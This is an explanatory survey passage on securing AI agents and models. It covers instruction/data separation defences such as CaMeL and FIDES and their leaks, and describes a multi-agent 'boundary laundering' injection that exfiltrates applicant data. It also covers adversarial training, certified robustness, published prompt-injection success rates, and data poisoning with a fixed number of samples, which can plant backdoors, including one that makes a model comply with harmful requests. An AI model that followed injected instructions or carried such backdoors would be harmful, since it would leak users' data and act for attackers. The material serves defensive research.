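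A planner that reads an untrusted e-mail becomes untrusted itself, and then it can do very little. FIDES avoids this by putting such text in a variable the planner can't see. If the next step depends on the text, the planner can have a quarantined model answer a restricted question, such as whether the e-mail asks for a meeting. A yes-or-no answer can't contain an injected instruction, so a policy can allow the planner to act on it, although the attacker may still be able to change a no into a yes.

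In tests with GPT-4o, 152 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, and none succeeded against FIDES with its policies enabled. These counts exclude cases that Costa and colleagues judged the benchmark to have scored wrongly. The FIDES result depends on correct labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a company labelling its own data wouldn't know which fields attackers would use.

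With its policies on, FIDES completed 59 percent of the office tasks. An ordinary agent completed 75 percent without policies but only 37 percent with them, so hiding untrusted text recovered much of the loss. In the travel environment, FIDES completed only 41 percent of tasks, while the ordinary agent completed 73 percent with the same policies. The policies permitted many travel tasks even after the agent had read untrusted text, and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables used to hide that text. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks.

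### What an injected message can still do

The most obvious remaining problem is false information. An injection cannot add actions to a fixed plan, but *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that it can produce a wrong answer, which the plan then uses. For example, a message to the e-mail assistant could make the quarantined model report the wrong delivery date. The employee would read that date in the assistant's own words, with no sign of tampering.

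The problem is worse when the user asks the agent to follow a document. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker replaces the bill with a different payment request. Garby and colleagues consider such attacks outside the scope of any defence that tracks where data comes from, because the user asked for the file to determine the payment. Blocking every payment based on a file would stop the attack, but it would also prevent the agent from paying legitimate bills.

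Separation only helps if the planner's program doesn't let the data determine the agent's actions. Another banking task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. In two runs with the policies off, CaMeL's planner wrote a program that looked for each possible instruction in the file and called the matching tool. The file's text therefore determined which tools the agent called, and both attacks succeeded.

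Another gap is *side channels*, which reveal information through a system's behaviour instead of through the data it sends. Suppose a program sends one of two harmless messages depending on whether a private note says yes or no. Anyone who sees which message arrives learns what the note says, even though neither message contains any of its text. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that tags that follow data but ignore choices based on that data can miss this leak.

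Garby and colleagues found two leaks of this kind in CaMeL. Its interpreter updates a variable's tag only when it changes the variable. If the program skips the change because of a secret condition, the variable keeps its "public" tag, even though its unchanged value reveals the condition. CaMeL also retries after a failed attempt, and whether a policy blocked the attempt can reveal one bit (a yes or no) about a secret. Repeated attempts can reveal the rest. FIDES's guarantee does not cover leaks through which actions the system takes and when, because Costa and colleagues judged that preventing them would rule out too many useful tasks.

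Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. For the e-mail assistant, the company would have to decide which addresses to trust, who may read each folder, and when to ask the employee for confirmation. Strict rules lead to many confirmation requests, and Willison worries that people who see too many will start approving them all.

These designs also require trust in more than the user's request. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), they usually assume that the user, the planner's model and the tools' code are trustworthy. If the company's vendor had planted a backdoor in the planning model, separating instructions from data wouldn't help much, because the attacker could tamper with the plan itself.

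Finally, some tasks can't be planned before the agent reads anything. A human assistant could act on "Deal with whatever the supplier is asking for", but a planner that hasn't seen the supplier's message can specify almost none of the steps. Costa and colleagues classified 5 percent of AgentDojo's office tasks as depending on the data in this way, 10 percent of its travel tasks, and over 40 percent of its banking and Slack tasks. The office figure supports the view that an e-mail assistant would lose little, but it reflects the benchmark designers' choice of tasks. Employees who know that the assistant can read their mail may well ask it for more open-ended help.

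### Proofs and checks before the plan runs

The leaks in CaMeL show that a sound design can still have mistakes in its code. Garby and colleagues respond with the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label and every operation updates it. They proved a property called *noninterference* for all programs in the language, and a computer checked the proof. In its strict form, noninterference means that an attacker's input *u* has no effect on the probability of any outcome *o* that the labels mark as trusted:

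P(o | u) = P(o | u′) for any two inputs u and u′

Their version is slightly weaker because it lets the input affect whether the program finishes. It also does not depend on the model resisting injections.

Strict noninterference would rule out useful tasks such as paying a bill stored in a file. The language therefore has a command, *endorse*, that treats a particular piece of untrusted data as trusted. The planner has to include this command in its program before any outside data arrives, and a reviewer can later see where the program made an exception.

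An agent written in the language completed 36 of 48 runs on AgentDojo's ordinary banking tasks with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both on the task of paying a bill from a file. The comparison with CaMeL isn't quite fair, because the new agent enforced only some of CaMeL's policies and could make exceptions to them. The sample is also small, at 16 different tasks. Still, the results suggest that a proven foundation doesn't have to make an agent less useful.

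CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL by Nikolaou and colleagues, examines the planner's program before any tool runs. It turns the program into a diagram of every path it could take, and software called a model checker tests each path against the rules. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT sends that path to the planner and requests a corrected program.

CaMeL's policies check one action at a time, so they aren't well suited to expressing rules about the order of actions or what must eventually happen. With CaMeLoT, the company could require the assistant to get a manager's approval before it sends any payment instruction. The researchers wrote seven rules for a security team's assistant and, for each rule, a program that broke it. CaMeLoT caught all seven violations and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers expected this result because they had chosen mostly rules that CaMeL couldn't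 enforce.

CaMeLoT can't replace checks made while the program runs. It reproduced 22 of 28 CaMeL policies, and the other six depend on facts that nobody knows in advance, such as who has access to a file at the moment of sending. It also has to assume the worst about loops and uncertain data, so it sometimes blocks safe programs.

### When one agent gives instructions to another

All these guarantees are for a single agent, but companies increasingly have one agent delegate work to others. The e-mail assistant might have one agent search the company's records and another send messages. In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that such a system can be insecure even if every agent in it runs CaMeL.

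In their demonstration, a user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent fetched the applicants' records from a database that contained an injected instruction. A coordinating agent had the records summarised and put the summary into its request to a third agent, which handled messages. The first two agents treated the text as untrusted data, but the third took the whole request as coming from its user. Its planner read the injected instruction and added a step that e-mailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers call this *boundary laundering*, because the text loses its untrusted label when it passes from one agent to the next.

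The solution, multi-CaMeL, reuses the idea of the parameterised query. It splits each request to another agent into an instruction, which can't contain anything derived from a tool's output, and a set of values, which the receiving planner can use but not see. The values keep their labels when they pass between agents.

They tested it on a version of AgentDojo that divides each environment's tools among several agents, with 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 percent when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. On AssetOpsBench, the new protocol lowered the completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

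The averages combine very different results from different models. Without any of these defences, 36.1 percent of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, but none did against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, since the benchmark's attacks don't adapt to the model, and participants in large competitions have successfully attacked every leading model tested. AgentDojo's standard attacks may now be too weak to show how much a separate defence adds for the strongest models.

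Multi-CaMeL also inherits the flaw in how CaMeL's interpreter updates its tags, so untrusted text could in principle end up in an instruction. Multi-CaMeL's guarantee applies only when each agent receives instructions from a single superior. Agents that share a memory or message each other freely have no clear boundary at which to separate instructions from data.

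## Avoiding vulnerabilities by training and by proof

CaMeL and similar designs leave the model as easy to fool but restrict what a fooled model can do. Another approach is to change the learned function so that hostile inputs fool it less often. Researchers have worked on this longest with image classifiers, because they can define a "small change" to an image exactly. This work is relevant to the e-mail assistant when it reads scanned invoices and other attached pictures, but the assistant's larger problem is text, for which nobody has an equally clear definition of a small change.

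### Training against the worst change

Ordinary training looks for weights that make a model's average loss small. *Adversarial training* looks for weights that keep the loss small even after an attacker has altered each input. Write θ for the weights, δ for the change to an input x, and ε for the largest change allowed. With D, h and l as before (the data distribution, the model and its loss), the objective is

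min_θ E_(x,y)∼D [ max_‖δ‖≤ε l(h_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner part finds the allowed change that hurts the model most, and the outer part finds the weights that do best on average against such changes. Aleksander Madry and colleagues popularized this formulation in 2017.

The usual way to measure a change to an image is by the largest change to any single colour value. Colour values normally run from 0 to 255, so ε = 8/255 lets an attacker shift every value in the picture by up to eight levels, which people barely notice. One training step then works like this:

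1. Take a batch of labelled images and add a small random change to each.
2. Work out, for every colour value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and move it slightly in that direction.
3. Pull back any value that has moved further than ε. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically about ten times.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images.

Each repetition costs roughly as much as an ordinary training step, so ten repetitions make training about eleven times as expensive.

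The repetitions climb from a random starting point, so another search might find a more harmful change. A model trained this way therefore has no guarantee of resisting attacks, and researchers can only attack it and count how often the attacks fail. A stronger attack can only lower that count. When researchers re-tested twelve published defences in 2025, including some that relied on training, attacks tailored to each defence got past most of them.

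### What robust image classifiers achieve

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests defended image classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Some of these attacks use full knowledge of the model, so a good score doesn't depend on keeping the model secret. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (Xiong, Buffett and colleagues, 2021) calls an attacker with full knowledge the worst case for the defender.

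*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's 186 models with undefended ones. The table shows the most robust model for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and for ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in a thousand classes.

| Test | Largest change | Robust model, ordinary images | Robust model, attacked images | Best undefended model, ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
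| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Attacks*, a collection of benchmark results, lists a 100 percent success rate for the same attacks against an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier. Adversarial training is a large improvement, but the attacks still turn about one in five of the robust model's correct CIFAR-10 answers into wrong ones, and an attacker who can choose which image to send will choose one of those.

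The robust CIFAR-10 model also makes about 13 times as many mistakes on ordinary images as the best undefended model. Some of that gap comes from the choice of network rather than the defence. When Bunzel compared each defended model with an undefended one of the same or a similar design, the defended models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the difference was 17.5 points, or 14.0 when only identical designs were compared. A company that rarely faces hostile images could easily lose more from these extra mistakes than from attacks.

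### Proof by adding noise

*Randomised smoothing*, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues analysed in 2019, gives a guarantee. It makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs an existing classifier on them all and returns the most common answer. The noise comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

Suppose the classifier gives the top answer, A, on a share p_A of noisy copies, and the runner-up, B, on a share p_B. The combined answer then stays the same for every change to the input smaller than

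R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The size of a change is now the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values.

The guarantee works because noise makes two nearby inputs hard to tell apart. If an attacker moves the input by a distance d, most of the noisy copies the system might draw could also have come from the original input. In the worst case, A's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ) and B's rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/σ). The radius R is the distance at which these two shares become equal.

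For example, take colour values scaled to run from 0 to 1, with σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

If the attacker moves the input by 0.3, A's share could fall from 90 to about 75 percent, but A still has the larger share. At 0.64, both shares could reach 50 percent, so the guarantee no longer holds.

A radius of 0.64 allows only a small change to each colour value if an attacker spreads the change evenly across an image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so each can move by only about 3 levels out of 255. An ImageNet picture usually has 150,528 values, so each can move by less than half a level. The attacker could instead change a single value by 64 percent of its range.

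Smoothing has the advantage of working for a network of any size, because the proof doesn't depend on the classifier's internal workings. Its drawback is that the classifier has to run many times, since the system can't calculate p_A exactly and has to estimate a safe lower limit from samples. If all the noisy copies agree and the accepted chance of error is one in a thousand, then with σ = 0.5, a thousand copies can certify a radius of about 1.2, and a hundred thousand copies only extend it to about 1.9. More noise also increases the radius for given shares, but it hides more of the image, so the classifier makes more mistakes.

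### What verifiers can prove

A *neural-network verifier* analyzes a trained network's weights directly and tries to prove that the network has a given property or find a counterexample. One such property is that no change of up to 2/255 makes the network classify a particular picture of a dog as anything else.

The basic method follows ranges of values through the network. If x lies between 2 and 4 and y between 1 and 3, then x − y lies between −1 and 3. But ranges don't record how values depend on each other. If a later step adds x − y and y − x, the true result is always zero, while the ranges alone allow anything from −4 to 4. The best verifiers keep track of some of these dependencies. If the result is still too imprecise, they split the problem into cases, for example one where a certain neuron is active and one where it isn't. Each further split can double the number of cases, so verifiers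 soon run out of time on hard problems.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 verifiers did in July 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 problems. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. Its results varied a lot between types of network:

| Task | Parameters in each network | Proved | Disproved | Not settled |
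|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The CIFAR-100 and transformer problems left out cases that a simple method could already prove, so those results look worse than they would on random images. The ImageNet result looks better than it should, because there were only 18 properties and some let the attacker change just a single pixel. Network size alone doesn't determine the difficulty. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, were hard to verify even with fewer than 80,000 parameters and changes of only 1/255, and language models have billions of parameters. The largest network in the previous year's competition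 also had 138 million parameters (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

The competition mostly used problems chosen to challenge the tools. A more practical measure is *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and for which a verifier can prove that no allowed change alters the answer. Ladner and colleagues report it for networks trained to make proofs easier. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2/255, one such network classified 83.5 percent of unaltered images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0 percent. At 8/255 the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 percent.

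RobustBench's leading model withstood attack on 75.3 percent of images at the same 8/255. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the networks differ and withstanding four attacks is weaker evidence than a proof. But a developer who requires proof must currently accept a much less accurate model. The proofs are also slow. Of 60,000 properties across six networks, α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 within 1,000 seconds each.

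Verifiers can have bugs, like any other program. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer the organisers counted as incorrect, although some of these came from faulty counterexample files rather than false proofs. The winner's only error was on a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties, far more than any other tool. That may be a real advance, but the set contains almost no properties known to be false, so it would rarely expose a verifier that wrongly reports networks as safe. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere.

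### Changes that the guarantee leaves out

Both kinds of proof and adversarial training start from a stated set of changes. An attacker who rotates a picture or puts a sticker on a road sign may alter many colour values by far more than ε, in which case the proof is still correct but doesn't apply to the attack.

Protection against one set of changes carries over poorly to others. *Auto-ART* (2026), a study of automated robustness testing, measured ten defended CIFAR-10 models against several kinds of change and reported an average robustness gap of 23.5 percentage points when each model faced the worst kind.

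Researchers can define other sets, such as all small rotations of a camera, but so far the proofs cover very little. One group of problems in the 2026 competition tests whether a network still recognises an indoor object after the camera moves. The leading verifiers settled 99 of the 100 problems, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, much less than a person holding the camera would move it by accident.

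For text, there isn't even an agreed set to start from, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning while a complete rewrite can preserve it. For the competition's text problems, called safeNLP, the designers took sentences such as questions to a medical chatbot and generated versions with typing errors, different words or new phrasing. They used a language model to turn each version into 30 numbers, then drew a box around the numbers for each sentence. The problem is to determine whether a small classifier gives the same answer everywhere inside the box.

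α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these problems, but it proved only 418 and found counterexamples to the other 662, even though the designers had trained the classifiers to resist such changes. Some counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence. More importantly, an attacker's wording might fall outside the box, and the proof covers only the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, and not the language model that produces the numbers. Certificates against poisoning have a comparable limit, since they typically cover only a stated amount of tampering with the training data.

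### Training a language model to rank instructions

Since developers can't list every harmful wording, they train language models on a more general rule about whose instructions take priority. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), by Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, describes one version, in which the developer's standing instructions rank highest, followed by the user's requests, then text from tools and websites. The software marks where each part of the input comes from, and the model is trained to use those marks.

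The model learns from training examples to follow lower-ranked instructions that are consistent with higher-ranked ones, and to answer as if the lower-ranked instructions were absent when the two conflict. For example, if an employee asks the e-mail assistant for a delivery date, and the supplier's message contains both the date and an instruction to forward the mailbox, the assistant should give the date and ignore the instruction.

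The model can't ignore every instruction in outside text. If the employee says "fill in the supplier's form as the supplier asks", the supplier's instructions are part of the job. The model has to determine which instructions fit the request, and an attacker can try to disguise a harmful instruction as one that fits. The ranking is only a learned tendency, unlike the fixed program in CaMeL.

Developers can strengthen the habit much as in adversarial training, by searching for injections that work and training the model to resist them. But this training covers only the wordings that testers or their software find, and text has no equivalent of ε to mark how far the protection extends.

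### The success rates developers publish

Some developers test their models against prompt injection and publish the results in a *system card*, a report that accompanies a new model. The July 2026 system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 includes results from a test for injections hidden in outside material. TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, reports that Anthropic developed the test with the security firm Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. The test has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, covering programming, tool use and operating a computer through its screen.

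Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2 percent of cases with one attempt and 2.0 percent within 15. The rates for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5 and 5.5 percent. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 16.5 percent of cases against Muse Spark, the best of the other companies' models, and 20.0 percent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Since Anthropic helped design the test and published the comparison, an independent repeat would be useful. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own card shows low failure rates for injections typed directly into the chat but higher ones for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content.

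The success rate of attacks on a model also depends heavily on the model's task and on who is attacking. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted every injection over 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment. When it operated a computer through its screen, 17.8 percent of attacks succeeded with a single attempt and 78.6 percent succeeded within 200 attempts. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1 percent.

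A perfect score on one test may not be repeated on the next. A later VentureBeat report describes a programming test of Opus 4.8 using a Gray Swan tool that adapts its attacks. The tool succeeded on 7.03 percent of single attempts without safeguards and 2.09 percent with them. This is probably because the test was harder, not because Opus 4.8 was worse than Opus 4.6 at programming securely. Rates from different system cards therefore don't form a reliable trend.

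The same caution applies to the best recent result. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real browsing, up to about 2.3 percent of situations could still be vulnerable (at 95 percent confidence), and attackers don't choose situations at random.

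### Why the number of attempts matters

A short formula shows how quickly an attacker's chances grow with repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1 percent and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Anyone who knows an employee's address can send the e-mail assistant a hundred differently worded messages, or one to each of a hundred employees.

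Real attempts aren't fully independent. The table compares the published figures with the formula to show how far the attempts depart from independence. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from a Gray Swan test of especially strong attacks, described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts, measured | Repeated attempts, if independent |
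|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7.2% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% |

The measured rates are always lower, probably because attacks almost never work in some scenarios and quickly succeed in others. In an extreme case, attacks might always work in one scenario out of a hundred and never in the rest. The average success rate would still be 1 percent, and repeated attempts would not increase it. But a company whose assistant matched the weak scenario would have no protection, and the average would not reveal this.

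If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 350 to have an even chance of success against Opus 5, compared with about 140 against Opus 4.8. This increase is useful to defenders, especially if someone notices the failed attempts.

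## Poisoned training data: controlling sources and detecting backdoors

Training can make a model harder to fool, but only if no one has tampered with the training data. An attacker who gets their own examples into the data can plant a backdoor, and later needs only one message containing the trigger, rather than hundreds of attempts, to fool the model. For the e-mail assistant, poisoned examples could enter through the vendor's training data, which probably includes text from the public web, or through messages from strangers in the company's own correspondence.

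### From a web page to a trained behaviour

A poisoned document can start as a web page that pairs a trigger phrase with the behaviour the attacker wants. A crawler, a program that downloads pages in bulk, may copy it. If the page gets past the developer's filters, it joins the data for *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token. Training on each poisoned page shifts the model's weights slightly, making the attacker's behaviour more likely when the trigger appears. Normal pages rarely contain the trigger, so little in the rest of the data counteracts the shift. The developer then trains the model to act as an assistant, which may or may not erase the backdoor. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor that survives, because they don't contain the trigger.

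Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the data, such as 0.1 percent. That would make large models harder to poison, since they train on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) presents evidence against this assumption. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Each model's data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, regardless of model size. Including repeats and some extra runs on more or less data, they trained 72 models.

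The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 means noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents didn't reliably create the backdoor at any size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's.

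Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned *fine-tuning*, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. This backdoor made Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The attack's success depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. This may be the more worrying result for the e-mail assistant, because a company's correspondents can reach its fine-tuning data more easily than a vendor's web collection.

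The study did not test pretraining of models above 13 billion parameters or backdoors that make an agent take harmful actions. It also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the training that turns a model into an assistant, and the researchers call earlier evidence on this inconclusive. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German.

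The number 250 probably isn't universal either. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, planted backdoors in an image classifier trained on about 1.28 million images. When the trigger was a large black square, the attack succeeded on 70 percent of test images with only 32 poisoned training images, while a single black pixel needed 1,281 to reach 67 percent. A backdoor that is harder to learn seems to need more poisoned examples, whatever the size of the dataset.

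### What a fixed number means for filtering

Suppose the attacker needs *N* poisoned documents to reach the model, and a filter removes a share *f* of them. The attacker then has to place

N / (1 − f)

documents in the collection. With N = 250 and a filter that removes 99 percent, this is 250 / 0.01 = 25,000. A filter that removes 99.9 percent raises it to 250,000. The size of the collection doesn't appear in the formula, so adding more clean text gives no protection, while improving the filter gives a lot.

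The calculation assumes that each document has the same independent chance of getting through the filter. An attacker who learns how to write ones that always pass still needs only 250 documents. Some poison may also be hard for any filter to recognise. Souly and colleagues mention a 2025 method that teaches a model a particular response without including that response in the training data.

Filters also remove harmless documents. The poisoned documents in the study averaged 1,680 tokens. If the clean documents were the same length, the largest model's data would contain about 155 million documents, and one in 620,000 would be poisoned. A filter with a false positive rate of 1 percent would flag about 1.5 million harmless documents along with the poisoned ones. A developer can do without 1 percent of the data, but nobody can read 1.5 million documents to find out whether an attack took place.

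### Controlling where the data comes from

In its own account of the study, Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting poisoned documents into a developer's training data, not producing enough of them. Controls on sources are meant to make it harder for those documents to get in.

The basic control is a *provenance record*, which lists where each document came from, when the developer obtained it, who contributed it and which checks it passed. The record lets a developer exclude sources, limit how much any one source contributes, and find everything from a source that later turns out to be malicious, although it doesn't stop poisoning by itself. The limit on each source should apply to the amount of text as well as the number of pages because, as Anthropic points out, an attacker who could guarantee that one page gets in could make that page longer.

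Hashes solve the narrower problem of pages that change after a dataset is published. Some public datasets are only lists of links, and each user downloads the contents separately. If a listed website changes hands, the new owner can replace its pages. When the list includes a hash of each original page, the downloading program can reject anything that has changed. It will also reject pages with harmless changes, so the dataset shrinks over time. As with signed model files, a match only shows that the contents are the same as before, so a page that was already poisoned when the curator listed it will pass.

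Sites that anyone can edit need a different control. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27 percent of the tokens in Dolma, a public training dataset that includes it. Volunteers correct many bad edits, but a dataset that copies a page before the correction will keep the bad edit. Developers can reduce this risk by using only page versions that have stood unchanged for some time.

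A company can restrict who contributes fine-tuning data. The e-mail assistant needs examples of the house style, so the company could train it only on messages that employees wrote. It would have to strip the quoted text from each reply, because otherwise the data would include strangers' messages. This would stop outsiders from poisoning the data, but not a dishonest employee or contractor.

### A guarantee from voting

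Filters and source controls reduce the amount of poison, but they guarantee nothing about the effect of the poison that gets through. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) provides a guarantee for classifiers. It uses a hash function to assign each training example to one of *k* parts. The assignment depends only on the example itself, so adding one example can't move any others to a different part. The method then trains a separate model on each part and returns the answer that gets the most votes from the models.

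An attacker who inserts or deletes one example changes one part of the data, and therefore at most one vote. Suppose 100 models vote 70 to 30 for answer A over answer B. Each vote that switches from A to B narrows the gap by two, so 20 switches produce a tie. If n_A and n_B are the numbers of votes, the answer stays the same for up to

ρ = ⌊(n_A − n_B − t) / 2⌋

insertions or deletions. The brackets mean rounding down, and *t* is 0 if the system resolves ties in favour of A and 1 if it favours B. In the example, ρ is 20 or 19. The inserted examples can contain anything. Altering an existing example counts as a deletion plus an insertion, so the guarantee covers only half as many alterations.

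The guarantee cannot exceed half the number of models, so strong protection requires many models. But each model then learns from fewer examples and makes more mistakes. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results on three image datasets. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions that the system provably withstands while classifying at least half of the test images correctly.

| Images | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Insertions or deletions withstood |
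|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

Handwritten digits are easy enough that a model can learn something useful from 50 examples. When Wang and Feizi tested the method on harder images, small versions of ImageNet's photographs, adding models lowered accuracy so much that the guarantee shrank too. One ordinary model was right 52.5 percent of the time, three voting models 35.9 percent, and sixteen 18.3 percent.

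Computation was less of a problem. Wang and Feizi used smaller networks for the smaller parts, which cut the total training time from 5.3 hours for the single model to 2.9 hours for sixteen. Classifying images took about six to eight times as long with the sixteen models as with the single one.

Voting can also work against more poisoning than its guarantee covers. Sixteen models can guarantee resistance to at most eight insertions, but with 1,281 poisoned images, the single-pixel backdoor succeeded against them only 0.35 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent against one model. Each model trained on only about a sixteenth of the poisoned images, apparently too few to learn such a subtle trigger. Voting helped much less against the large square, reducing the success rate from 95 to 84 percent with 128 poisoned images.

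Voting reduces accuracy less when the developer trusts the examples and doubts only their labels, which is roughly the position of a company that hires outsiders to label its own documents. Every model can then learn general features from all the examples and use only its own part of the labels. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi reached 89.0 percent accuracy, and for at least half of the test images the guarantee held against up to 392 false labels.

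Finite Aggregation, introduced in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), reuses each example in several overlapping training sets and gives stronger guarantees than the basic method. But *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of poisoning defences, explains that such methods assume the attacker contributes only a small part of the data. They also need a short list of possible answers to vote on. The company could use voting for a small classifier that sorts invoices, but not easily for a model that writes free text and needs far more training data.

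### Detecting backdoors in classifiers

Poison that gets through may leave a trace in how the trained model represents its examples. Brandon Tran and colleagues used this idea in 2018 for a method called *spectral signatures*. The developer trains a classifier on the suspect data and then examines one class at a time:

1. Run every training example with that label through the model and record the numbers in its last hidden layer, R(x).
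2. Subtract the class average, R̄.
3. Find the direction *v* in which the results vary most.
4. Give each example the score ((R(x) − R̄) · v)², remove the examples with the highest scores, and train again.

The method works because poisoned examples share the trigger. If a dog classifier has learned that a white square means "dog", the square strongly shifts the hidden-layer values of all the images that contain it in a similar direction. These images stand out from those of real dogs, even if their raw pixels looked unremarkable. The developer still has to guess how many examples to remove, and a very small amount of poison may not affect the direction of greatest variation. An adaptive attacker can also choose examples whose hidden-layer values resemble those of clean ones.

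A buyer who has only the finished model can't examine the training data, but can try to reconstruct the trigger. *Neural Cleanse*, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, searches for the smallest patch that makes a classifier assign a given label *t* to any image. Let *m* be a mask that marks where the patch goes, and *p* the pattern inside it. The search minimises

E_x [ l(h((1 − m)·x + m·p), t) ] + λ‖m‖

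The first term is small when the patched images receive label *t*, and the second is small when the patch is small. The buyer repeats the search for every label. Getting a model to label a cat as a dog normally takes a large change to the image, but in a backdoored model a few pixels may be enough. A label with an unusually small patch is therefore suspicious. The test may miss a trigger that covers much of the image.

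This search doesn't carry over well to language models, which have no short list of labels. Their vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens, so there are more than 10²² possible triggers of just five tokens.

### Scanners for language models

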